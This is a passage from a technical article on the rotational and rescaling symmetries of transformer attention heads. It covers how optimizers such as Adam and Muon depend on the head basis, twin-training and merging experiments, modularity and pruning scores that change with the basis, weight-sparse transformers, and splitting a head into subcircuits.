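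For a given W_QK, the smallest possible sum of squared entries in W_Q and W_K is twice the sum of the singular values of W_QK. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore penalizes the singular values of their product, which favors low-rank products. The penalty reduces the freedom in the head basis from GL(d_h) to O(d_h), but leaves the rotation undetermined. A balanced head has special directions, the eigenvectors of the shared Gram matrix, which one can compute from W_QK alone, but the penalty doesn't align the stored axes with them.

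Under gradient flow with weight decay at rate λ, a general theorem by Marcotte and colleagues implies that the imbalance C shrinks as e^{-2λt}, so the head approaches balance without singling out any axes. This can be slow, since with a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Most large language models train with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. On the first step, the averages contain only one gradient, so the update is almost exactly the learning rate times the sign of each gradient entry.

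If the gradient for one column of W_K in a two-dimensional head is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). Rotating the head basis by 45 degrees also rotates the gradient, to (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the new coordinates, which is along (1.41, 0) in the original basis. The two runs start from the same function and use the same data, but their first steps are 45 degrees apart.

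Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers are equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting weights simply rotates the whole training run. A rule that uses only the current gradient g of a factor, here a d_h by d matrix, is equivariant exactly when its update has the form g H(g^T g) for some matrix function H. The matrix g^T g is the same in every rotated basis, so a rule of this form treats all these bases alike. Gradient descent is equivariant, with or without momentum. So is Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of its accumulated gradient to one. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not, because each at some stage applies a nonlinear operation, such as squaring, entry by entry.

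Some changes of basis don't affect training with Adam. Reordering the head's coordinates only reorders the squared gradients, and flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged, so Adam trains the altered head in exactly the same way. Singh checked this on a simpler problem, recovering a hidden 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements by training two factors whose product should match it. Across 12 instances, a reordering with sign flips left Adam's fitted matrix unchanged to machine precision. A random rotation that moved the starting weights equally far changed the fitted matrix by a third of its size.

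Yet the average recovery error was about the same, at 0.544 in the original basis and 0.537 after rotation, a difference within noise. Singh points out that this is expected because the starting weights are independent normal draws, whose distribution rotation does not change, so no basis can be better for Adam on average. The axes still affect which solution Adam finds.

Adam also doesn't preserve the conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that steps along the sign of the gradient and found numerically that it conserves nothing unless both factors are single numbers. In Singh's recovery task, the factors started almost exactly balanced. Gradient descent ended with an imbalance of 0.06 (the overall size of the difference between the two Gram matrices), and Adam with 5.37. Muon treats all rotations alike but still ended at 1.65, so equivariance doesn't guarantee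 balance. AdamW's decay step multiplies every weight by the same factor, which reduces the imbalance, but the Adam part of the update can create it again. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a published model's heads are balanced. One can compute C from the weights and, in a plain head, rebalance the factors without changing the head's function.

### The twin experiment

Singh also tested basis dependence in actual attention heads. The main model is a transformer with two layers of four heads and a width of 64, so that each head has 16 dimensions. It learns addition modulo 47 from 40% of the possible sums. It has no biases and no query-key normalization, which keeps the rotational symmetry exact. Singh trained pairs of copies on the same data in the same order for 1,500 steps, with four kinds of pair:

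- In a gauge twin, a random rotation of each head's queries and keys separates the copies at the start, so they compute the same function.
- An identity twin is an exact rerun, which checks the code.
- In a noise twin, one copy's weights differ by a perturbation of about 10^-7, which shows how far tiny errors grow on their own.
- A different-initialization twin starts from independent random weights, which shows how far apart unrelated runs end up.

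The identity twins never separated. The table gives the relative distance between the copies' output scores on held-out sums for the other relevant pairs.

| Optimizer and twin | Start | After step 1 | After step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000003 | 0.000020 |
| Scalar-Adam, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000043 |
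| Muon, gauge | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared number instead of giving each its own step size, which makes it equivariant. Adam's gauge twins diverged at the first step by four orders of magnitude more than its noise twins. By the end of training, the gauge twins' query-key products W_QK were 56% apart on average, so they were not just rotated copies of the same solution. Muon's gauge twins also ended far apart, but so did its noise twins, which points to growing rounding errors rather than a preference for certain axes. The final distance alone would have been misleading, so the experiment needed the noise twins as a control.

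The first-step split recurred in every larger model Singh tried, up to six layers of width 256, and on character-level text. In float64 arithmetic, twins trained with the equivariant optimizers stayed within about 10^-15 of each other at that step, while twins trained with Adam differed by 0.002 to 0.011.

The twins still performed about equally well. On modular addition, their accuracies on held-out sums differed by at most 0.0023, and on text, one pair ended with losses of 1.579 and 1.585. However, the modular addition models reached only about 40% accuracy on held-out sums with any of the optimizers, so that experiment mostly compares different ways of fitting the training set.

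Singh also found that the optimizers' changes to W_QK differed in effective rank, which counts the singular directions weighted by how evenly the singular values are spread. Each change could have had a rank of up to 32, because it is the difference of two matrices of rank 16. The effective rank averaged 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. Muon's was 17.8 after 1,500 steps, but at the same training loss as SGD it was only 14.3, while Adam's was 17.3.

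The choice of axes explains at most part of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Scalar-Adam removes the dependence on the basis, but it also removes all other differences in step size between weights. In the matrix recovery task, Singh separated these effects with an intermediate rule that shares one step size across the internal coordinates and lets it vary along the outer dimension. This rule is equivariant, and it closed about 60% of the gap in effective rank and 30% of the gap in recovery error. Effective rank depends only on the product, so it is the same in every head basis, and a higher value is not evidence that the stored axes are special.

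### What merging the twins costs

If two copies differ only by a rotation, undoing it and averaging their weights does not raise the loss. Singh used this as a further test. For each head, he rotated one twin's queries and keys to bring them as close as possible to the other's. He then averaged the two models and compared the held-out loss of the average with the mean loss of the twins.

Merging Adam's gauge twins on character-level text raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the natural-log unit of the loss). The change was between −0.0004 and 0 for the equivariant optimizers and zero for Adam's noise twins. Merging SGD's gauge twins raised the loss by 0.68 nats without the alignment and by nothing with it, so the alignment works. Adam's gauge twins have different products, so no rotation can make them match.

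The increase in loss is small, though. Merging models from different random starts raised the loss by 1.72 nats on the same text, about 33 times as much. On modular addition, the two increases were 0.005 and 4.42.

The increase in loss from merging also disappears when the twins share some training before they split. Singh trained one model for a while, rotated a copy, reset the optimizer and continued training both. On modular addition, the increase was gone after 25 shared steps, the shortest period he tried. On text, it was still between 0.026 and 0.059 nats after 25 or 50 steps, but fell to about 0.003 after 100 and was slightly negative after 300. Singh also rotated copies of the public GPT-2 small model and then fine-tuned them with Adam on Shakespeare. Merging these copies did not raise the loss if he aligned them first, but raised it by 0.85 to 1.19 nats if he did not.

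Twins can average well and still differ. After 300 shared steps on text, their query-key products still ended 28% apart, compared with 54% for twins that split at the start. The starting basis seems to matter most in the first hundred steps or so, when it can push the twins toward solutions that do not average well. Later, it still changes the weights but no longer pushes the twins toward such solutions.

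Singh found the same basis dependence in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a low-rank product BA to add to a frozen weight matrix. On text, adapters trained with Adam ended with products that differed by 28%, and merging them raised the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. He merged these adapters by averaging the products rather than the factors, so the choice of basis didn't affect the merge.

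### Adding a preferred direction on purpose

Another approach is to break the symmetry deliberately and see whether the model benefits. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) adds random biases to each head's queries and values. The model doesn't learn these biases. The training code draws new ones for every batch, and the model uses their averages at inference. The entries of the query bias have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation that rises from 0.05 to 0.15 across the 64 dimensions. The entries of the value bias have a mean of either 0 or 0.5 and the same standard deviation in every dimension.

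The bias varies because a fixed one would single out only one direction and leave the head free to rotate around it. Ordinary learned biases don't single out any direction, because they can rotate together with the weights.

The optimizer Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) motivated this work. It treats the weights as a body that moves without friction and slows down as the loss falls. Each rotational symmetry then conserves an angular momentum. Silverstein and colleagues argue that this conservation wastes movement on rotations and hinders exploration. They trained GPT-2-sized models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens of web text, using four optimizers. SOAP is an Adam-like method that works in a rotated basis estimated from past gradients, and SGDM is SGD with momentum. The first two columns below give the best validation loss of two runs with different random seeds, with a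 mean of 0 for the value bias. The third column comes from a separate comparison.

| Optimizer | No biases | Random untrained biases | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| SGDM | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | 3.38 |

These results appear to fit the theory well. ECD, SGDM and SOAP at least approximately respect the rotational symmetry, and all three improved when the biases broke it. AdamW, which already depends on the axes, got worse. In runs with a value-bias mean of 0.5, ECD's average loss over four seeds also fell, from 3.88 to 3.39.

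The learned biases don't fit this explanation, because they leave the symmetry intact but did about as well as the random ones for ECD and SOAP and much better for SGDM and AdamW. Silverstein and colleagues concede that the main benefit may come from having biases at all. The gain also depends heavily on the activation function in the feed-forward layers. The runs in the table used PReLU, which has a trainable slope. With the more common GELU, ECD's average loss was 3.17 without biases and 3.14 with the best random setting for each seed. In single GELU runs of the other optimizers, only Adam improved, which reverses the earlier pattern.

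Their measurements of rotation raise another doubt. In the ECD models without biases, rotation made up at most 0.4% of the speed of the query and key weights and about 14% of the speed of the value and output weights. Because these components combine like the sides of a right triangle, a 14% share still leaves 99% of the speed for other directions. The share also did not fall when the biases broke the symmetry. Wasted movement can therefore hardly explain a drop of 0.58 in the loss, although the biases might still help exploration. On the value side, a bias with zero mean and equal variance in all dimensions has no preferred direction on average, so every rotation of the values remains equivalent over all of training, even though each batch breaks the symmetry.

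A query bias increases attention to tokens whose keys point the same way, so a model can increase attention to a class of tokens by turning their keys toward the average bias. Silverstein and colleagues compared that direction with the key of every token in the vocabulary, and took the 15 best-aligned and 15 worst-aligned tokens for each of the 144 heads. In the PReLU models trained with ECD and both biases, the top tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with the bias, compared with 0.49 in models without biases. In one first-layer head, the best-aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Overall", while word fragments such as "oll" and "arn" came last. Sentence openers were more common among the top tokens than the bottom ones in all 12 ECD models they examined.

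So the models learned to use the direction they were given, but it is much less clear whether this helped them reason. On 14 small logic and pattern tasks, accuracy (whether the right token was among the top five predictions) rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points with a standard deviation of 8.8, which the paper calls statistically insignificant. Models that favored punctuation gained more, with a correlation of 0.72 across 11 models, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.21 to 0.92. The alignment test also uses only the token vectors, whereas heads in later layers receive a residual stream that earlier layers have changed.

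The direction that turned out to be readable is the average query bias, (0.5, 0.5, ..., 0.5), which lies along the diagonal of the head's space and gives every coordinate equal weight. The result therefore doesn't make any single key dimension interpretable. The bias acts through the residual-stream vector W_K^T b_Q, which is the same in every head basis. One could read off the corresponding vector in GPT-2, which also has learned query biases.

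### Are the trained coordinates special?

Suppose a plain head's starting weights are independent normal draws with equal variance, and the head is trained with an equivariant optimizer such as SGD or Muon. Rotating its queries and keys together gives an equally likely starting point. The optimizer preserves this rotation throughout training, so the trained head and its rotated copy are also equally likely. Any measure of the coordinates, such as how many of them a person can label, must therefore have the same distribution before and after a random rotation. This means the head's stored axes can look meaningful only by luck. The argument is no longer exact if the starting weights come from a uniform distribution, and in a RoPE head it covers only rotations within each coordinate pair.

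This argument does not apply to Adam, because Adam is equivariant only under reordering and sign flips. No particular dimension is special in advance, but the axes as a set could be. They are certainly detectable after the first step, when nearly every entry of the change in W_K has the same absolute value. A random rotation would destroy this pattern, so someone given a rotated copy of the change could work out the original axes, though they would learn only which coordinates Adam had used and nothing about language.

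A direct test would record the keys of a head trained with Adam on a large sample of text, measure how heavy-tailed each coordinate is (how often it takes extreme values relative to its typical size), and repeat the measurement after many random rotations of the head. People could also judge what activates each coordinate in the original and rotated versions, without knowing which version they were looking at. A model trained with SGD would serve as a control. Singh's twin experiment does not make this comparison, because it measures products, ranks and losses, which do not change when a finished head is rotated. The alignment test by Silverstein and colleagues concerns only a single direction that they chose themselves.

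Heavier tails in the stored basis would show that Adam makes its axes statistically different from other directions. Showing that the axes are meaningful would also require the stored coordinates to be easier to label than the rotated ones. The rotation takes one small matrix multiplication per head, so anyone who reports a feature in dimension 17 of a head's keys can check whether random directions in the same head look just as meaningful.

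## Can a head's internal dimensions be divided into modules?

One can always sort a head's stored dimensions into groups, but it is hard to judge whether a grouping is good because the usual scores depend on the stored weights. In a plain head, rotating the head basis can change such a score from perfect modularity to none without changing the head's function.

### How a modularity score works

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, developed a widely known score of this type for image classifiers. They turn a network into a graph in which each neuron is a node. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. For a division of the nodes into groups X_1 to X_k, the score is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

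    n-cut = Σ_i (edge weight leaving X_i) / (sum of edge weights at each node of X_i)

An edge inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of edge weight that crosses between groups, so a low n-cut means the network is clusterable. A large network has too many divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place each node at a point in space, then groups nearby points. Most of their results use 12 groups.

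A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones can have a low n-cut, which indicates modularity, even if the weights are arranged at random. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, usually 50 times per network, and computed the n-cut of the shuffled versions. Digit classifiers trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights had an average n-cut of 9.06, compared with 10.02 without the penalty. Shuffled versions of the penalized networks averaged 6.50, so the trained arrangement was less modular than a random one.

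Networks trained with dropout and then pruned did better, averaging 8.35 against 9.25 for their shuffles. All five networks scored lower than every one of their shuffles. Still, about 70% of their edge weight crossed between groups, compared with 77% for the shuffles. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

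None of these networks had attention heads, but Filan and colleagues faced a milder form of the basis problem. A ReLU neuron's incoming weights can be rescaled if its outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. When they trained networks to have a low n-cut, this rescaling could lower the n-cut without making the network more modular. They prevented this by resetting the norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights to √2 after every training step.

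That repair is enough for a feed-forward layer, since the n-cut doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. But a head's internal dimensions can also be rotated without changing its output, and rescaling individual dimensions can't undo a rotation.

### One function with every score

Consider a head that reads two residual coordinates and has two internal ones, with W_Q and W_K both equal to the identity matrix I. Its query-key product is also I. Now rotate both factors by an angle t:

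    W_Q = W_K = (cos t, -sin t; sin t, cos t)
    W_QK = W_Q^T W_K = I   for every t

To build the graph, we link each residual coordinate to each head coordinate with an edge whose weight is the sum of the absolute query and key weights between them. One group contains the first residual coordinate and the first head coordinate, and the other group contains the second of each. The two edges inside the groups then weigh 2|cos t| each, and the two edges between the groups weigh 2|sin t| each. The share of edge weight that crosses is

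    |sin t| / (|sin t| + |cos t|)

which here is exactly the n-cut divided by two. The table shows this share alongside three other common measurements. For magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, we remove the smaller half of the entries in each matrix.

| Rotation t | Share of edge weight crossing | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | W_QK after magnitude pruning |
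|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4.00 | 4 | I |
| 15° | 0.21 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.93 I |
| 30° | 0.37 | 5.46 | 4 | 0.75 I |
| 45° | 0.50 | 5.66 | 4 | undefined, since all entries tie |

At 0 degrees the head consists of two separate modules. At 45 degrees every edge has the same weight and there are no modules. Past 45 degrees, pairing each residual coordinate with the other head coordinate gives a better division, whose score returns to zero at 90 degrees. The rows of both matrices have length one at every angle, so normalizing them would not remove the effect.

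Comparing a head's n-cut with that of its shuffled weights doesn't remove the dependence on basis either. Take a head with 64 residual and 64 internal coordinates, and let W_Q and W_K be the same orthogonal matrix, built from four dense 16 by 16 blocks along the diagonal. Dividing the head into four groups gives an n-cut of zero, and shuffling the edge weights raises it by scattering them outside the blocks. A random rotation of the head basis leaves W_QK equal to the identity but turns both factors into the same uniformly random orthogonal matrix. The entries of such a matrix behave almost like independent normal draws, so the rotated head is only about as clusterable as its shuffles.

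### Which measurements survive a change of basis

The same check works for other measurements of a plain head. The table sorts them by the largest group of basis changes that leaves them unchanged, with the residual stream's coordinates held fixed.

| Unchanged under | Measurements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All of GL(d_h) | Attention patterns; head outputs; W_QK, W_OV and their singular values; the subspaces of the residual stream that the head reads and writes; the effect of removing the whole head | The matrix M or N cancels, or only changes which vectors describe the same subspace |
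| Only O(d_h) | Lengths of queries and keys; cosines between keys; norms of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O; norms of their gradients | Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but stretches do not |
| Neither group | Single coordinates; the number of zero weights; the result of magnitude pruning; clusterability | They refer to individual axes, which a rotation mixes |

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that queries and keys have no fixed inner product that is invariant under all of GL(d_h). Doubling every key and halving every query leaves the head's function unchanged but multiplies any inner product between two keys by four, so only an inner product that is always zero would stay the same. This argument shows that lengths depend on the choice of basis. Uniform doubling leaves cosines unchanged, but an uneven stretch can change them, like the one in the first section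 that moved two keys from 45 to 84 degrees apart.

An analyst who wants to know whether a head treats two tokens alike can compare W_QK x_i with W_QK x_j instead of comparing their keys. W_QK x_j determines token j's score for every possible query token, so two tokens with the same vector always get equal scores. The cosine between these vectors is unchanged under all of GL(d_h), and computing it requires only one extra multiplication by W_Q^T for each key.

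With RoPE, every permitted change of basis also preserves the contribution of a whole coordinate pair. Such a change can still alter the cosines between keys, because it can stretch each pair's keys by a different factor.

### Rankings based on gradients

Gradient norms are in the middle row of the table. A common way to shrink a model is to compute the gradient of the loss for each head's weights and remove the heads with small gradients, on the assumption that they are unimportant. *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests what happens to such rankings when only the head basis changes.

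The method multiplies the query weights of head h by a number c and divides its key weights by c. As with the factor of ten in the previous section, the gradients g_Q and g_K change in the opposite direction to the weights, so the head's combined score S becomes

    S(c)² = |g_Q|² / c² + c² |g_K|²

If neither gradient is zero, S² has a minimum of 2|g_Q||g_K| and no maximum. Each head can have its own c, so we can raise the heads' scores separately to rank the heads in any order. The paper proves this. The result also holds with RoPE, and with GQA it applies to groups of heads that share keys.

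The experiments rescaled either the query-key or the value-output side of 66 attention layers in classifiers for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The rescaling changed no predictions, but in the median case only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. In 324 tests on one small model, DistilBERT, the average overlap between the top three before and after was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with aggressive rescaling.

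The paper also removed the lowest-ranked 15% of heads across whole models. The largest difference came from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews. Its original and rescaled versions made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, the original version had 50.92% accuracy, close to chance, and the rescaled version had 94.84%. The published weights gave the worse ranking, so the stored basis isn't a safe default.

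A gap of 44 percentage points is the largest of 14 such comparisons and should not be taken as typical. The public models in the study were already close to balanced, since equalizing the norms of their paired matrices took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But some compression methods rescale weights in function-preserving ways before anyone computes a gradient. Even mild rescaling of values and outputs produced a gap of 17.9 points on a paraphrase task, though the gap on movie reviews was below one point.

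These experiments rank whole heads. Rankings of the dimensions inside a head are even less stable, because rotations affect them too. The same paper proves a result for low-rank products that also applies to a full-rank W_QK with at least two internal dimensions. Depending on the basis, deleting one labelled dimension can change the product by any amount equal to or greater than its smallest nonzero singular value, measured in the Frobenius norm.

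Several replacements for the raw gradient gave identical top-three lists in all 66 tests. One removes each head in turn and measures the effect on the model, which takes a separate evaluation per head. Another balances the norms of the paired matrices before computing gradients. A third needs less computation and multiplies each matrix's gradient norm by the matrix's own norm, so that c cancels. The paper also derives a score that is unchanged under every invertible change of basis. This score measures the gradient on the product, restricted to changes that keep the product's rank. It gives one number per head and none for single dimensions. Agreement between bases doesn't make a ranking correct. With balanced gradients, both versions of a model always lost the same heads, but removing them could still reduce accuracy.

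### Avoiding the head basis

The simplest remedy for modularity scores is to treat the head as one node and leave its internal dimensions out of the graph. The edges must also come from basis-invariant quantities. For example, the norm of a column of W_QK can measure how strongly a head's keys depend on one residual coordinate. The norm of the same column of W_K is unsuitable because stretching the head's internal basis can change it. This approach can't detect a head that does two unrelated jobs, since it treats each head as a single unit.

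Some published work on modularity in transformers leaves out attention. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) covers an image model and the language model Mistral 7B. The researchers grouped each layer's feed-forward neurons by their input weights, with 96 groups per layer in the image model and 128 in Mistral, and measured which neurons mattered for which kinds of image or text. They measured the neurons after the activation function, where single coordinates do have a privileged status.

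In the image model, Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons until accuracy on one class of images fell by a chosen amount. When they aimed for a drop of 80% instead of 50%, the damage was much less confined to that class. They suspect that the attention layers, which they had left unmodified, were still passing on too strong a signal.

One can also build the graph from the product W_QK. Each residual coordinate has one node on the query side and one on the key side, and the absolute values of W_QK's entries are the edge weights. In the two-dimensional example, this graph has two separate modules at every angle t because it contains no head coordinates.

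For one GPT-2 head, the graph has six times as many edges as the query and key matrices have entries. The larger problem is that it groups the coordinates the head reads rather than the head's internal dimensions. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis either, so the result may still depend on the coordinates chosen for the whole model. Using tokens or well-supported feature directions as nodes would avoid this, but the analyst would have to justify the choice of features.

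A RoPE head allows a finer division on the query-key side, with one node per frequency pair. For each pair, we rescale the queries and keys so that their weight matrices have equal norms. We score the edge between a residual coordinate and a pair by taking the two key weights that connect them, treated as a vector, and adding its length to the length of the corresponding query vector. The basis can still be rotated within each pair, but this doesn't change the lengths, so for generic weights the score is the same in every head basis that RoPE permits. RoPE doesn't constrain the basis of the values, so they have no comparable division.

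### Searching for the most modular basis

If the score varies with the basis, one might define a head's modularity as the best score it reaches in any basis. Over all of GL(d_h), this definition fails completely in the two-dimensional example. Suppose the product is (1, 1; 1, -1), so that each residual coordinate on the query side interacts equally strongly with both on the key side. We can store the head as

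    W_K = (10, 0; 0, 10),   W_Q = (0.1, 0.1; 0.1, -0.1)

The large key weights connect each residual coordinate to only one head coordinate, while the query weights that do the mixing are tiny, so only about 1% of the edge weight crosses between the groups. Replacing 10 with a larger number can bring this share arbitrarily close to zero. The same method works for every invertible product of this size, so every such head would count as perfectly modular.

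The search alone also creates structure in heads with more residual dimensions than internal ones. In almost any GPT-2 head, some change of basis turns 64 of the 768 columns of W_K into an identity matrix. This creates 4,032 zeros, about 8% of the matrix's entries, without any training for sparsity.

Requiring balanced factors rules out the extreme stretches and leaves only rotations to search over. The lowest crossing share is then 0.29 for the product (1, 1; 1, -1) and 0 for the identity, so this version of the score distinguishes the two functions. But 0.29 is still well below the 0.5 of a graph with equal edges, even though this product mixes the coordinates completely. To interpret a low value, an analyst would have to run the same search on random products with the same singular values and see whether the trained head has a lower crossing share.

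The search also takes a lot of compute, because a head with 64 internal dimensions has 2,016 directions of rotation. Even then, the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The best basis may not be unique either. In the small example, every rotation over a range of 45 degrees reaches 0.29.

### Training a model to have a basis

One can train a model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, so that its coordinates are no longer interchangeable, instead of looking for a good basis afterwards. In the table for the rotated head, that sum rises from 4.00 to 5.66 between 0 and 45 degrees, while the sum of squares stays at 4. The penalty therefore favors the modular version of the head over the rotated one, while ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squares, doesn't distinguish between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the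 general point that, for learned dictionaries of features, a sparsity penalty on single coordinates leaves only the freedom to reorder them and flip their signs.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) presents Brain-Inspired Modular Training. According to *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the method gives every neuron a position in space, penalizes absolute weights more heavily for longer connections, and swaps neurons to shorten those connections. Liu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because neither the loss nor the common penalties depend on the order of the neurons. In an attention head, the loss and ordinary weight decay are also unchanged by any rotation of its internal dimensions, so their argument would apply even more strongly there.

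Modules produced this way show that a modular solution exists, perhaps with some loss of performance, but not that an ordinary model contains the same modules. Filan and colleagues also trained small digit classifiers with a penalty that encourages clusterability. After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it, but the penalty also lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

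The most detailed application to attention is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also used small heads, mostly with 16 dimensions, and kept only the largest entries of each query, key and value, typically a quarter of them.

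Keeping only the largest entries is a nonlinear operation on individual head coordinates. Rotating the coordinates first changes which entries are kept, so a rotated head computes a different function. The coordinates can still be reordered, flipped in sign or rescaled by a common factor without changing the function, but they can't be mixed arbitrarily. These heads therefore have a privileged basis by construction, and Gao and colleagues can reasonably treat each query, key and value dimension as a separate node.

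Some of the resulting circuits are very small. One model uses two feed-forward neurons and one attention head to decide whether a Python string should close with a single or double quotation mark. Within the head, one key dimension detects the opening quotation mark and one value dimension carries its type. The two neurons and two dimensions have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

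To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on a task at a target level. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of that difference could come from the head basis, because the individual query, key and value dimensions in an ordinary dense head are arbitrary, and rotating them before pruning might give a smaller circuit. Feed-forward neurons and residual coordinates also count as nodes, so the head basis is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

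The main drawback is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. The circuits also become less tidy on harder tasks. For example, a circuit that counts nested brackets uses six attention dimensions and residual channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

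Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps, called bridges, between the two. Changing a "quote type" channel in the sparse model and mapping the change across a bridge made the dense model more likely to predict the other quotation mark. But the bridges connect the models' residual streams, not the dimensions inside their heads, so finding an interpretable key dimension in the sparse model doesn't identify one in the dense model.

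### A test with random bases

Anyone with access to a model's weights can check whether a claim about head dimensions depends on the basis. *Same Function, Different Gradients* uses a version of this test with rescaling, and it extends easily to rotations:

1. State the claim as the result of a fixed procedure, such as "this head's n-cut is below 0.1" or "these are its ten most important key dimensions".
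2. Balance each pair of factors with a symmetric stretch, then apply a random rotation to each head, including its biases. In a model with GQA or RoPE, draw only from the rotations that the architecture leaves free.
3. Run the original and changed models on the same text. If their outputs differ by more than rounding error, the change was not function-preserving and the test is invalid.
4. Repeat the whole procedure from step 1 on the changed weights, for a few hundred random rotations.
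5. Do the same with moderate stretches, for example by factors between one half and two.

Step 2 includes balancing because rotations have a uniform distribution to draw from, while general invertible matrices do not. Without balancing, the "typical" score over all bases would depend on how far the analyst chose to stretch them. Repeating the whole procedure also matters, because the intermediate numbers may change even when the final result does not. For example, rescaling changes a matrix's norm and its gradient norm but not their product.

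Rotated heads are a better baseline for a modularity score than heads with shuffled weights, because every rotated head computes the original function, while shuffling usually changes it. In the two-dimensional example, with the best pairing at each angle, the crossing share averages 0.28 over random rotations. It falls below 0.05 for about one rotation in 15, so a stored head with a share that low would be only mildly surprising. Very low shares should be much rarer by chance in a head with 64 dimensions, and the analyst can measure how rare they are.

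A claim about a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, passes automatically because changing the basis doesn't change the attention pattern. If a claim fails and the stored basis scores about as well as the random ones, nothing supports the supposed modules except the choice of coordinates. If the stored basis scores better than nearly all the random ones, that needs an explanation, and the training method may provide it. For example, Adam's updates depend on the axes, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights favors particular axes.

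The models of Gao and colleagues would fail at step 3 because a rotation changes their outputs. This failure shows that their key dimensions are part of the function the models compute. In a model with sparse weights but ordinary queries, keys and values, the rotation would leave the outputs unchanged but would not preserve the zeros in the weights. The model's modules would still be a real product of training, but a different set of weights could hide them without changing the model's behavior.

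## How can one head be split into subcircuits?

A head may do several jobs, such as finding names and marking the start of the text. A subcircuit is the part of the head's computation that does one of them. The individual dimensions of a plain head depend on the head basis, so we instead write W_QK or W_OV as a sum of simpler matrices and ask whether each term has its own function. What a term does depends on which of the two matrices we split.

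### Output terms add, attention terms multiply

Suppose we split the value-output product as W_OV = B_1 + B_2. The head's output becomes

    h_i = Σ_j A_ij B_1 x_j + Σ_j A_ij B_2 x_j

which is what two heads with the same attention pattern would write. The split is exact for any choice of B_1 and B_2, and deleting B_2 leaves the output of B_1 unchanged. A GPT-2 head with a W_OV of rank 64 is therefore equivalent to 64 tiny heads, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction back.

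A sum of query-key terms adds scores, and the softmax exponentiates those scores before normalizing them. The unnormalized attention weights of the terms therefore multiply. If A¹ and A² are the attention patterns that two terms would produce alone, the head's actual pattern is

    A_ij = A¹_ij A²_ij / Σ_m A¹_im A²_im

Suppose one term gives three source tokens the scores 2, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 2 and 2. Alone, each term would put 47% of the attention on each of the two tokens it favors. Added together, the scores are 2, 4 and 2, which puts 79% on the middle token. Averaging the two patterns would put only 47% there. The terms act like a soft "and", favoring the token that scores high on both, and the head has no separate attention pattern for either term.

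Because the softmax ignores constants, a term can add a lot to the score of the attended token and still have no effect, as long as it adds the same amount to every other token. To measure what a term does, we have to compare source tokens. For tokens j and m, the quantity that adds up across terms is the log of the attention ratio:

    log(A_ij / A_im) = Σ_r (s^r_ij − s^r_im)

where s^r is the score from term r. In the example, the second term supplies the whole advantage of the middle token over the first token.

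A head with two query-key terms and two value-output terms therefore doesn't generally contain two smaller heads. Both value-output terms use the same combined attention pattern, so we can't pair each with its own query-key term. The head can still behave like two different heads on different tokens if, for any given query, only one query-key term distinguishes between the sources.

### The singular value decomposition

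The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms whose directions are perpendicular on each side:

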